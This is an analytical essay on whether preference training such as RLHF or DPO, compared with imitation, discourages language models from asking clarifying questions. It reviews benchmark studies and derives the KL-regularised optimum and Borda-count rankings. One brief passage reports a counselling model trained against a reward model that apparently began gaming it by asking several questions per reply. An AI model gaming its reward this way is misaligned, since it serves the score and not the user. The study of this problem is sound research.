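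Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 comes closest to testing RLHF, and it shows no consistent gain. On AmbiBench, text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, did best with informative instructions, while text-davinci-002, which was trained with FeedME, did best with 20 examples. Ye and colleagues tested both on 21 datasets of conventional language tasks and found them about equal on most, though text-davinci-003 was worse at classifying sentiment and at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. If RLHF helped especially with ambiguity, text-davinci-003 should have beaten text-davinci-002 on AmbiBench while matching it on these clearer tasks. But AmbiBench accepts only an X or a Y, and most of InstructGPT's training requests were for open-ended writing, where RLHF may help in ways that AmbiBench can't measure.

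T0++'s failure is equally poor evidence against instruction tuning. The model has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as davinci, and OpenAI's smaller feedback-trained models also failed. Ouyang and colleagues had tuned a full-sized GPT-3 on T0's data for their own comparison. Testing a model like that would have separated the effect of size from the effect of the examples.

A similar comparison on existing datasets supports a more limited conclusion. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave davinci and text-davinci-002 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules. In one set, all the positive reviews were about films and all the negative ones about restaurants, so the label could stand for sentiment or subject. They then tested the models on cases where the rules disagree, such as a positive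 restaurant review. Both models favoured sentiment. On tasks with pairs of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, davinci tended to rely on superficial cues such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 followed the meaning the dataset's creators intended.

Si and colleagues also added instructions to use the less obvious feature. The instruction raised text-davinci-002's use of that feature from 30.5% to 54.7% of cases, but slightly lowered davinci's, from 46.9% to 44.5%. A model trained by imitation alone can thus become much more responsive to a stated intention, although the different starting model may account for part of the change. Even with the instruction, text-davinci-002 followed its default in nearly half the cases.

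### Training on ambiguous examples

Tamkin and colleagues wondered how a model trained to follow instructions had learned to resolve unclear ones. They noted that some of InstructGPT's training requests consisted of an instruction followed by worked examples. If some of those examples fitted more than one task, the model could have learned by imitation to look for the intended task. OpenAI had not released the data, so the researchers tried to produce the same effect in plain davinci.

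They ran the experiment three times, each time setting aside one pair of features, fine-tuning davinci on the four remaining tasks and testing it on the two held-out tasks. The training set had 272 prompts, 68 from each task. Each prompt contained four to 20 labelled sentences, for a total of roughly 3,300 sentences. They also fine-tuned a second copy of davinci on control prompts in which only one feature varied. For instance, a control prompt might include both humans and animals but place all of them indoors.

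The model trained on ambiguous prompts matched text-davinci-002 in all three runs and appeared to do better over the first eight sentences. The control model did not improve. Both copies were trained on the same kinds of sentences, labels and layouts, so familiarity with the format cannot explain the difference.

The training loss may explain this. In a control prompt, only one feature changes, so a model can predict the labels without considering any alternative. In an ambiguous prompt, a model that follows the wrong feature mislabels about half the sentences. To reduce its loss, it has to check which feature has matched the labels so far, and learning to do this also helps when the features are new.

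This experiment is better controlled than the comparison between davinci and text-davinci-002 because only the examples change, while the starting model and the method stay the same. It shows that imitation can teach a model to resolve this kind of ambiguity and that the choice of examples can decide whether the model learns to. It doesn't show that the method is unimportant, because the researchers did not apply preference training to the same prompts. The held-out tasks also closely resembled the training tasks, since in both the model had to choose between two possible rules for labelling a short sentence. A real request may have many readings and seldom comes with 20 examples.

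In an appendix, Tamkin and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 on a more realistic task, writing commands that create storage space on Amazon's cloud service. They gave it two examples in which the customer had a Japanese name and the storage was in Japan, then a new customer with a name from elsewhere. The examples left it unclear whether all storage belonged in Japan or whether the location depended on the name. The model placed the storage outside Japan far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name of the same national origin as the new customer's almost eliminated the problem. The researchers suggest fine-tuning on examples like these but did not try it.

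*Ambig-DS* (2026) applies AmbiBench's matched design to data science. Each of its 112 tasks has a fully specified version and an ambiguous one that leaves open what the agent should predict or how its work will be scored. It excludes some candidate tasks because the scoring rule was still obvious from the task or the required file format after the prompt was edited. Real requests often contain such clues, which AmbiBench's templates deliberately leave out.

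### Teaching models to recognise ambiguity

AmbiBench gives models no way to respond that a request is unclear. Later researchers have used imitation to teach this response. *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a question is ambiguous to a model only if the model's knowledge includes more than one possible answer. Its method, Alignment with Perceived Ambiguity (APA), uses the model to help choose its own training examples.

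The model first answers a set of short factual questions, and the researchers set aside those it gets wrong. It then rewrites each of these questions to be more specific. For example, it turns "How many pages in a brave new world?" into a question about the 1932 edition of Aldous Huxley's book. The researchers compare the model's uncertainty about the original question *x* and the rewritten question $\hat{x}$, using the average entropy over the *N* tokens of each:

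$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v} p_i(v)\log p_i(v), \qquad \text{gain} = H(x) - H(\hat{x}).$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability the model gives token *v* at position *i*. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. If the added detail reduces entropy by more than a set threshold, the method treats the original question as ambiguous to this model, even if human annotators had marked it as clear. The model then writes a request for clarification, such as "Which edition of the book are you interested in?" The researchers fine-tune the model on these requests and an equal number of questions it had answered correctly.

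They then kept the method fixed and varied the examples, so their results bear directly on the view that examples matter most. The table gives scores for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on ambiguous questions from four datasets that it had not trained on. Scores run from 0 to 100 and fall when the model misses an ambiguous question or asks for clarification of a clear one.

| Source of the ambiguous training examples | Questions about places | Questions about time | Trivia | Freebase |
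|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, random choice | 39.3 | 38.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 |
| Human labels, smallest gain | 35.0 | 36.0 | 70.3 | 79.2 |
| Human labels, largest gain | 41.0 | 39.3 | 74.0 | 82.2 |
| Model's own perception (APA) | 43.1 | 41.9 | 75.7 | 84.9 |
| Full human-labelled set | 41.5 | 36.9 | 71.3 | 80.3 |

The full set contained 10,036 examples and the other four contained 3,088 each. Results varied between runs by up to about two points, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. But training on examples that the model itself perceived as ambiguous gave scores five to eight points higher than training on those with the smallest gain, and also did better than training on a labelled set three times as large. An untrained Llama 2 could detect ambiguity when prompted to look for it, but it then asked for clarification on far too many clear questions. Its score on clear questions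 about places fell from 30.4 to 7.3, whereas APA raised it to 41.0.

These scores show whether a model asks a question, but little about how good the question is. Models that had learned stock phrases generally scored slightly higher than those that had learned to name the source of the ambiguity. Kim and colleagues studied only short factual questions and left RLHF and DPO for future work.

Current models may already be able to recognise ambiguity. Su and Cardie found that models can often identify an ambiguous question when told to classify it, yet rarely ask for clarification when told to answer it. Training examples would then have to show models how to respond to an ambiguity as well as how to spot it.

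Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, tested examples of this kind on conversations about company finances. Two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, almost always answered ambiguous questions directly at first. After supervised training, they correctly asked for clarification on 68% and 71% of ambiguous turns, and became only one or two points less accurate at choosing to answer clear ones. A suitable set of demonstrations taught Llama 3 when to ask, which its earlier RLHF had evidently not done.

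The final answers improved much less. When the models correctly chose to ask on an ambiguous turn, Llama then gave the right answer only 28% of the time and Qwen 18%. Multiplying these figures by how often each model asked gives correct answers on just 19% and 13% of all ambiguous turns. One reason is that a model can recognise that something is missing and still ask about the wrong thing.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) compares imitation with reinforcement learning in a more controlled setting. A model plays a shopping assistant that has to work out which item a customer means. It earns one point for the right item, loses one for the wrong item and loses 0.1 for each question it asks. The model first learns to imitate an oracle that knows the answer and supplies the best action at every step. After this training, it averaged 0.938 points. Further training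 with either of two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and ArCHer, did not improve the result, and ArCHer averaged 0.918.

This result favours the view that examples matter more than the method, but another result from the same study is evidence against it. The researchers had added 18,600 synthetic episodes to the training set for imitation because real conversations rarely required several questions. Without these episodes, imitation scored only 0.908. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 0.945 by training only a small component that chooses between asking and answering. A better method thus made up for the missing examples. The reward came from an automatic check of the chosen item, so the study doesn't show how training on human preferences would have compared.

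### The cost of suitable examples

Critics of this view can reply that ambiguous training examples are narrow in scope and hard to produce, whereas people can compare answers to almost any request. AmbiBench's 272 training prompts were easy to produce because a template generated the sentences and the correct labels, but no template can produce a good response to an unclear request for a business plan. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes good collaborative dialogues as scarce. Companies keep their users' conversations private, and paying people to write specialised ones is expensive.

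The newer methods reduce this work but do not eliminate it. APA needs questions with known answers, and Khebour and Krishnaswamy relied on a dataset whose annotators had marked every object a customer might mean. Reinforcement learning can need similar labels. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards useful questions during training, but someone still has to mark each training question as ambiguous or clear. Putting a few examples in the prompt takes less work than training on many. In *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which tested questions about images with missing context, this helped only slightly and did worse than supervised training.

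Developers can also have another model write the examples. When Su and Healey used GPT-4o to extend their training conversations, the gains were small and soon levelled off. Huang and colleagues had worse results with synthetic conversations. They took writing tasks from 25 professional fields, hid the expected procedure and format, and let a model ask up to five questions before GPT-4o wrote the document. A judge model then scored the document against a checklist. Supervised training on synthetic conversations lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score from 0.50 to 0.46 and GPT-4o's from 0.51 to 0.47. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for each question that uncovered hidden information, raised Qwen's score to 0.65.

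Poor examples could explain this failure as well as a poor method could. The model that wrote the synthetic conversations had seen the hidden requirements, so it may have asked questions that only someone who already knew the answers would think to ask. The reinforcement learning reward was also computed automatically, without human preferences. The study did use preference training in one comparison, where GPT-4o trained with DPO on questions from real meetings scored 0.57. That was better than the result from the synthetic conversations, but both the method and the source of the questions were different.

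The cost argument supports collecting human judgements more than it supports RLHF. Raters can judge an answer to almost any request, and OpenAI also used such ratings in FeedME, which trained the model to imitate the highest-rated answers. With vague requests, this approach has the same weakness as RLHF, because the raters may not know what the user meant.

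## The view that human feedback discourages clarifying questions

Some researchers argue that raters usually prefer a guess to a clarifying question, even when they don't know what the user meant, because of how developers collect their judgements. A rater normally sees only one request and two replies. A confident guess looks like a finished answer, and no user is present to object if it answers the wrong question. The benefit of asking would come in later turns that nobody has written, so a clarifying question looks like no answer at all, and a model trained on many such judgements would learn to guess.

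*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how raters read, includes an example that fits this view. A user asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One reply includes a question about whether they want "something like a teriyaki marinade, or a Cajun mix". The rater preferred the other reply, which mentions mayonnaise and mustard, then describes mayonnaise's use as a weapon as the most interesting thing about it.

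Longer conversations don't necessarily solve the problem. The public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) includes conversations with several turns, but its raters compared only the last assistant turn, so they didn't judge any earlier clarifying question that had made the final reply possible.

When it launched ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI acknowledged that its models "usually guess what the user intended" when they should ideally ask. It attributed the models' wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, but it did not give a cause for the guessing.

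### Why judging one reply favours guessing

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, put the argument in mathematical form. Let *g* be the user's goal, *q* the request and *U* the value of the exchange to the user. The best policy π, or way of responding, maximises the expected value of the whole conversation:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(g,q)\sim\text{users}}\big[\,U(g, q, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots)\,\big],$$

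where each *a* is a reply from the model and each *o* is the user's response to it. RLHF, as developers usually do it, maximises the value of a single reply:

$$\pi^{\text{RLHF}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(g,q)\sim\text{lab}}\big[\,U(g, q, a_1)\,\big].$$

The two objectives differ in two ways. The word "lab" marks the first difference, which is that raters may have the wrong idea of what users want. The second is that the second objective leaves out everything after the first reply. Suppose a user wants a film that meets four requirements but mentions only one. A guess that meets two of them by chance scores 0.5. A question scores nothing at that point, although the recommendation that follows might meet all four. The second objective therefore favours guessing, while the first favours asking because it counts what comes later.

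However, the second formula does not require a question's value to be zero. A rater can imagine the user's response and score a good question highly, as OpenAI's rules for evaluating InstructGPT allowed when a request was too confusing. The argument therefore depends on how raters treat questions in practice, which Herlihy and colleagues did not measure. In their experiments, they examined how a finished model behaves and what the user loses as a result.

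A language model first classified 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It labelled more than 23% of them critically underspecified, meaning they were hard to answer well without the missing facts. One example was "Suggest me places near 72nd St where I can park my car." GPT-4 answered even these requests directly far more often than it asked a clarifying question.

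The researchers then had GPT-4 recommend films to a simulated user with up to four requirements, and measured the share of those requirements that each film met. When GPT-4 asked a few questions first, its recommendations one turn later were much better than those it gave when it answered immediately. The gain was largest when the request had revealed at most one requirement. A first reply that listed options for several possibilities did worse than a direct answer, because many of the films were irrelevant. Questions were also the shortest replies. Direct answers to the vaguest requests were the longest, because GPT-4 added explanations and extra recommendations.

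A prompt was enough to change this behaviour. When GPT-4 was told to ask about important factors only if the user had left them out, it asked many questions about very vague requests and still answered complete ones directly. Its recommendations improved most for the vaguest requests, so it was evidently able to ask useful questions, though it seldom did so by default.

The simulated users always gave truthful answers, while a real person might lose patience and leave. The study also did not include a version of GPT-4 from before RLHF. Judging single replies could produce the fault it shows, but Herlihy and colleagues present the link to RLHF as a conjecture.

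### Replacing the expert in human conversations

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared models before and after preference training, which comes closer to a test of the cause. They studied grounding, the work that people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other. They counted three acts:

- A clarification request checks the meaning of something already said, as in "did you mean...?"
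- A follow-up question takes what was said as understood and asks for more. When someone says that their friends are upset about their new job, a follow-up might be "Are you happy about the new position?"
- An acknowledgement, such as "I see", only signals understanding.

The first is a clarifying question in the strict sense, but a follow-up can also bring out information that a vague request lacks.

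The researchers took 100 human conversations from each of three settings: emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. For every turn by the expert (the supporter, teacher or persuader), they gave a model the conversation up to that point and had it write a replacement. GPT-4 then labelled the acts in the human and model versions. Each test used the original conversation, so a bad reply from the model could not affect later ones.

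They measured how often each act occurred and whether it occurred at the same points as in the human conversation. For the second measure they used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of turns on which human and model match and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If a supporter asks for clarification in 3% of turns, a model that never asks will match the supporter 97% of the time. Its kappa is still zero, since chance alone would produce that result. The figures below multiply kappa by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement.

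GPT-3.5's replies were on average 77.5% less likely than the human turns to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, people asked for clarification in 3.05% of their turns and GPT-3.5 never did. In the English lessons, people asked for it in 3.77% of their turns and GPT-3.5 in 0.57%.

To look for a cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained the open model Mistral 7B with instruction tuning and then DPO, testing it on emotional support at ten points in each stage. Agreement with people showed no trend during instruction tuning but fell during DPO, with correlations between training steps and agreement of −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.78 for clarifications and −0.89 for acknowledgements. They started DPO from the instruction-tuned version with the best agreement, and that high score may have been partly luck. This could explain an initial drop but not a steady decline.

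The correlations measure only how consistently agreement fell, so the next table shows how much it fell. The table also includes results for Archangel, a set of models that other researchers had trained to compare methods. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. Rates are percentages of turns.

| Model | Follow-up rate | Follow-up agreement | Acknowledgement rate | Acknowledgement agreement | Clarification rate | Clarification agreement |
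|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9 | 36.4 | 12.9 | 30.1 | 3.1 | 48.5 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 20.0 | 18.5 | 12.1 | 26.9 | 0.5 | 12.4 |
| Mistral, then DPO | 16.0 | 15.3 | 19.1 | 19.3 | 0.9 | 9.8 |
| Llama 7B, untuned | 15.6 | 18.2 | 15.3 | 22.8 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Llama 7B, instruction-tuned | 15.2 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 28.6 | 2.2 | 14.4 |
| Llama 7B, then DPO | 11.2 | 12.1 | 16.1 | 18.2 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
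| Llama 7B, then PPO | 12.1 | 13.2 | 14.1 | 19.5 | 2.6 | 6.5 |

The human agreement figures come from pairs of counsellors who wrote the next turn independently. Even they often chose different moments, and their score for clarifications is based on only four cases.

The Mistral experiment provides little evidence about human raters, because its DPO data came from UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset in which a language model rated the answers. The Archangel models learned from three collections of human feedback, and their agreement with people fell more sharply than Mistral's, by around 40% on average after either PPO or DPO. The three acts also became less frequent, by an average of 7% after PPO and 12% after DPO.

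In the comparisons behind those averages, follow-up questions became rarer in all three, but the rate of clarifications fell slightly in Llama after DPO, rose after PPO and doubled in Mistral. These clarification rates are so low that a few turns could account for the changes. Mistral's doubled rate represents no more than about ten turns after DPO, and the margins of error on its clarification agreement scores are larger than the scores. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that preference training reduces follow-ups and weaker evidence that it makes clarifications less well timed. It does not show that preference training makes clarifications less common.

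Many of the acts would also matter little to someone who wants a shopping list or a piece of code. The researchers read a sample of cases in which a human supporter had used one of the acts and GPT-3.5 had not. Of the cases they could classify, 44% involved acknowledgements that showed empathy, which a grieving person may need but a user asking for a database query does not. Another 39% involved follow-ups, and only 17% involved clarifications.

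The researchers also counted questions in UltraFeedback, where the assistant asked a question in 13.77% of preferred answers and 18.35% of rejected ones. The difference is far too large to be chance, and it fits the claim that single-reply judgements disfavour questions. But the count includes every kind of question, even a closing "Would you like more detail?" that a judge might reasonably consider padding. A scoring bug also affected UltraFeedback. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that correcting the ratings changes the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, so the gap would need to be checked against the corrected ratings.

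Telling a model to ask more questions only partly helped. When a prompt told GPT-3.5 to use clarifications, follow-ups and acknowledgements but not to overuse them, it asked follow-ups in 42% of turns, up from 11% and well above the 28% for people. Its agreement with people on when to ask follow-ups rose from 12 to 26, so some of the new questions were better timed. Clarifications rose from zero to 1.2% of turns, but agreement with people on when to ask for them was slightly worse than chance.

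### From divided raters to confident scores

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models cannot identify which pairs of answers divide raters. They also measured how strongly such models favour one answer over the other. One type, trained on majority ratings, predicts helpfulness on a scale from one to five. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.22 when they diverged. The gap was 1.34 when different raters strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most raters had called the pair a tie.

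These averages include disagreements with causes other than underspecified requests. But if the same pattern holds for a request with two reasonable readings, the model receives nearly as clear a reward for answering the favoured reading as for giving a plainly better answer.

Language models that act as judges are just as decisive. In one of the two datasets, a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs people disagreed on and 73.1% of those they agreed on. When Zhang and colleagues had a judge score replies to underspecified requests, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and clarifying questions averaged 6.94. They also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In six underspecified cases, one of the competing models asked for clarification, and the model that asked lost five times. Six cases are few, but judges'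 verdicts also influence how models behave when developers train on them.

People can instead prefer a clarifying question when they judge the whole exchange. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) reports a test with 100 ambiguous factual questions, each judged by three raters. The raters compared a list of answers to every reading with an exchange in which they first answered a clarifying question and then received the one answer that fitted. A majority preferred the exchange for 59 questions and the list for 33. All three raters preferred the exchange for 23 questions and the list for 5, and they never all preferred the list when it covered more than three readings.

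The contrast with the 6.94 and 8.48 is suggestive, but the two tests used different requests and different kinds of judge. The human raters could also assume that the clarifying question would lead to a fitting answer. It often doesn't, as Su and Healey found in their finance conversations. A cautious rater might reasonably give a question a lower score for that reason, even when considering the later turns.

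### How reliable the raters are

Other recent experiments support the doubts that Ghafouri and colleagues raised about raters' preferences. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then justify their choice. In 200 trials, Wu showed participants the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it when asking for the justification, and they failed to notice in 91% of these trials. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

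Raters also change their minds over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgements after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Ghafouri and colleagues examined pairs of similar exchanges scored by the same person in the PRISM dataset. The typical rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of their pairs. One person scored an identical reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The researchers accept that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better.

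Unreliable raters are not necessarily biased against questions. Random errors would weaken a preference for asking as much as a preference for guessing. Wu's experiments on reward models suggest that such errors could still do harm when the two responses are close. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, whereas reversing the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. Choices between a sensible guess and a sensible question may well be close.

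The second problem is that noisy labels can lead a reward model to favor longer responses. When Wu reversed half the labels at random, leaving the model nothing reliable to learn from, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Clarifying questions were the shortest replies in Herlihy and colleagues' experiment, so noisy labels could lower their reward even if no rater disliked questions. Wu did not test this.

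### Questions in real conversations

The conversations in *Grounding Gaps* were between paid participants or between teachers and students, with models added afterwards. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined ordinary use through logs from WildChat and Bing Chat, two services that ran on OpenAI models. It compared these logs with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which one person plays the assistant.

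The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns. Users clarified in 6% of theirs and asked roughly 16 times as many follow-ups as the models. In 45% of turns, the models wrote more than the user had reasonably asked for, as often happens when an answer covers several readings of a request.

The human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, so a low rate is not a fault in itself. But human assistants gave too much in just 5% of turns, and users restated or corrected their requests in about 7% of theirs, compared with about 23% when talking to a model. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, which differed across the collections.

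Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In WildChat, 12% of users' first messages showed signs of a misunderstanding, but the chance rose to 30% for a message that followed one with such signs. Of returning users' sessions, 10.7% were restarts, in which the user came back within half an hour to make an earlier request again.

Shaikh and colleagues turned some of the WildChat requests into a test of 1,740 tasks called RIFTS. The right response to each task depends on a trained predictor's forecast of what the user will do next. If the forecast is that the user will have to correct or clarify something, the assistant should ask a question first. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time otherwise. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose to 54% when it was given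 the predictor's output on which requests called for a question.

These scores probably overstate the problem. RIFTS counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request that needs clarification, so it gives no credit for a short list of common causes, which would be a good reply. The logs also can't show why the models guessed, because they include no version from before preference training. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that the guessing may start earlier, since even models without instruction tuning lean towards carrying out instructions.

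A model can also ask too many questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores models on whether they resolve an unclear question and subtracts a penalty for the turns they take. K2-Think V2 succeeded fairly often, but its overall score was strongly negative because it took too many turns. If preference training makes a model like this ask fewer questions, its users may be better off.

Preference training can even encourage questions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a counselling model trained over several turns against a preference reward model. During training, the researchers' system added a penalty for replies that ask two or more separate questions, which suggests that the model had begun to do so. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) says that clarifying questions remain rare in practice, but it also cites work that used DPO to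 teach models to ask them, by scoring each question on the accuracy of the final answer it led to. The objection therefore applies most strongly to judging a reply before the user has responded to it, and developers can change that practice while still using human preferences.

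## What each training objective rewards when a request has two readings

Even with perfect data, imitation and preference training might teach a model to handle vague requests differently, because their objectives differ. Suppose people ask an assistant who won "the football final", and 60% of them mean soccer while 40% mean American football. The assistant knows both results, but nothing in the wording shows which sport the person means.

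### Imitation copies the split

Suppose developers hire many people to write demonstrations, and each one answers for whichever sport comes to mind, in the same proportions as the users. If the model gives the soccer answer with probability *p* and the American football answer otherwise, its average loss is

$$-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at *p* = 0.6. A model that was nearly certain of soccer, with *p* at 0.99, would have a loss of 1.85 instead of 0.67, because it would give the American football demonstrations a probability of only one in a hundred.

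The trained model therefore answers for soccer 60% of the time, regardless of which sport the user meant. It satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of users, while a model that always answered for soccer would satisfy the 60% who meant soccer. The demonstrators had reasons for choosing one sport or the other, but the model has no access to those reasons, so it chooses at random in the same proportions.

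Developers can recover the missing eight points without preference training by having the model always give its most probable answer instead of drawing one at random. They could also tell the demonstrators to give both results, and the model would learn to do the same. But a model trained only by imitation cannot learn that an answer the demonstrators rarely wrote is better than the ones they usually wrote.

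### Reward with a drift penalty

RLHF maximises expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For any one request this problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step. The quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The reward *r* equals β times the logarithm of exp(*r*/β), so it can move inside the logarithm. Define

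$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to maximise then becomes

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

*Z* does not depend on the new model π, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible model is π*. It assigns each answer a probability proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β).

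Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a belief update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same for training on checkable answers, since only the source of the reward changes.

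To apply it to the football question, suppose a few demonstrators gave both results and a very few asked which sport the user meant. Each guess earns a reward equal to the share of users it satisfies. The covering answer earns 0.8, since everyone gets what they wanted but has to read more. The clarifying question earns only 0.3, because the raters judge it before the user has replied. With β = 0.1, the optimum is as follows:

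| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Old probability × exp(reward/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 57% | 0.6 | 403 | 230 | 62% |
| American football | 38% | 0.4 | 55 | 21 | 6% |
| Both results | 4% | 0.8 | 2,981 | 119 | 32% |
| Clarifying question | 1% | 0.3 | 20 | 0.2 | under 0.1% |

Average reward rises from 0.53 to 0.65. The covering answer becomes eight times as common, an increase that could not have come from choosing among the demonstrators' usual answers. The clarifying question almost disappears, although the objective does not penalize questions as such.

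If the reward took later turns into account and rose to 0.9 for the clarifying question, the model would ask it about 18% of the time. The question would then have the highest reward of the four responses, but the soccer answer would still appear 51% of the time because it started out 57 times as likely. A response that starts out *k* times less likely than another needs a reward that is higher by β log *k* to become equally likely. For the clarifying question and the soccer answer, that difference is 0.40.

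The demonstrations therefore still matter. If 5% of them had contained a clarifying question instead of 1%, with the other answers in the same proportions to each other, the same reward of 0.9 would have raised the question's share to 53%. If the starting model asked a clarifying question only once in a million responses, the question would need a reward lead of 1.3, which is impossible when rewards run from 0 to 1. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

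Language models seldom give any text a probability of exactly zero, but in practice reinforcement learning has trouble teaching a model to ask clarifying questions if it almost never asks them. The reward model scores only answers that the model writes during training, so it gets almost no questions to score. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) similarly notes that reinforcement learning struggles to improve a model that starts out poor, while imitation gives a model no feedback on answers outside the demonstrations.

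A smaller β makes the starting model matter less. With the question's reward back at 0.3, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the covering answer's share from 13% to 79%. These are the shares at the optimum of the training objective, and developers often stop training before reaching it.

### When the starting model's bias counts twice

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the starting model can distort the result even when the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. Suppose the only possible answers are soccer and American football, and the reward model's scores imply a 60% to 40% preference for soccer. With β = 1, the new odds are the starting odds times the odds implied by the reward model. If the starting model already answers soccer 60% of the time, the new odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which raises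 soccer's share to 69%. The result matches the preference only if the starting model was evenly split.

Real starting models divide probability very unevenly between answers. When Xiao and colleagues drew two answers to the same prompt from Llama 2 7B, the model usually assigned one a vastly higher probability than the other. They suspect length is partly responsible, because an answer's probability tends to shrink with every added token. Changing the measure of drift does not remove the bias, since any such penalty still compares the trained model with the starting model.

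For plausible answers, the proposed remedy replaces the drift penalty with a bonus for variety, −log π(*y*). The optimal model then reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly. In tests on Llama 2 7B, a measure of the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57.

Matching preferences makes sense for the cases Xiao and colleagues have in mind, such as a restaurant chain that wants to know how many customers would choose a vegan dish. It makes less sense for a request with two readings, where each user has only one in mind. A model that split its answers 60/40 between the readings would satisfy only 52% of users, as the imitator did. The proportions show how common each reading is, but drawing answers in those proportions serves individual users poorly.

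### What happens when developers pool comparisons

The football calculation assumed that the reward equals people's average satisfaction. Real reward models are trained on comparisons, which carry less information. Suppose 60% of raters take the question to be about soccer and 40% about American football. Each rater privately scores an answer for their own reading 1, an answer for the other reading 0, and the covering answer 0.8. The averages are then 0.6 for soccer, 0.4 for American football and 0.8 for the covering answer, as in the table.

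Raters who think of soccer prefer the soccer answer to the covering answer, 1 to 0.8, and raters who think of American football prefer the covering answer, 0.8 to 0. The soccer answer wins 60% of the comparisons. Each comparison records only which answer won, so the soccer answer's wins by 0.2 count as much as its losses by 0.8.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's assumed reading "hidden context", their term for anything that influences a judgement but that the reward model does not receive as input. They prove that a standard reward model, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others:

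$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} P(a \succ b),$$

where *A* is the set of possible answers and an answer's comparison with itself counts as one half. With only the two guesses and the covering answer available, the counts are:

- soccer: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57
- covering answer: (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.50
- American football: (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.43

The reward model now gives the soccer answer the highest score. This answer also started out more probable than the covering answer, so it stays more probable at any value of β in the RLHF objective.

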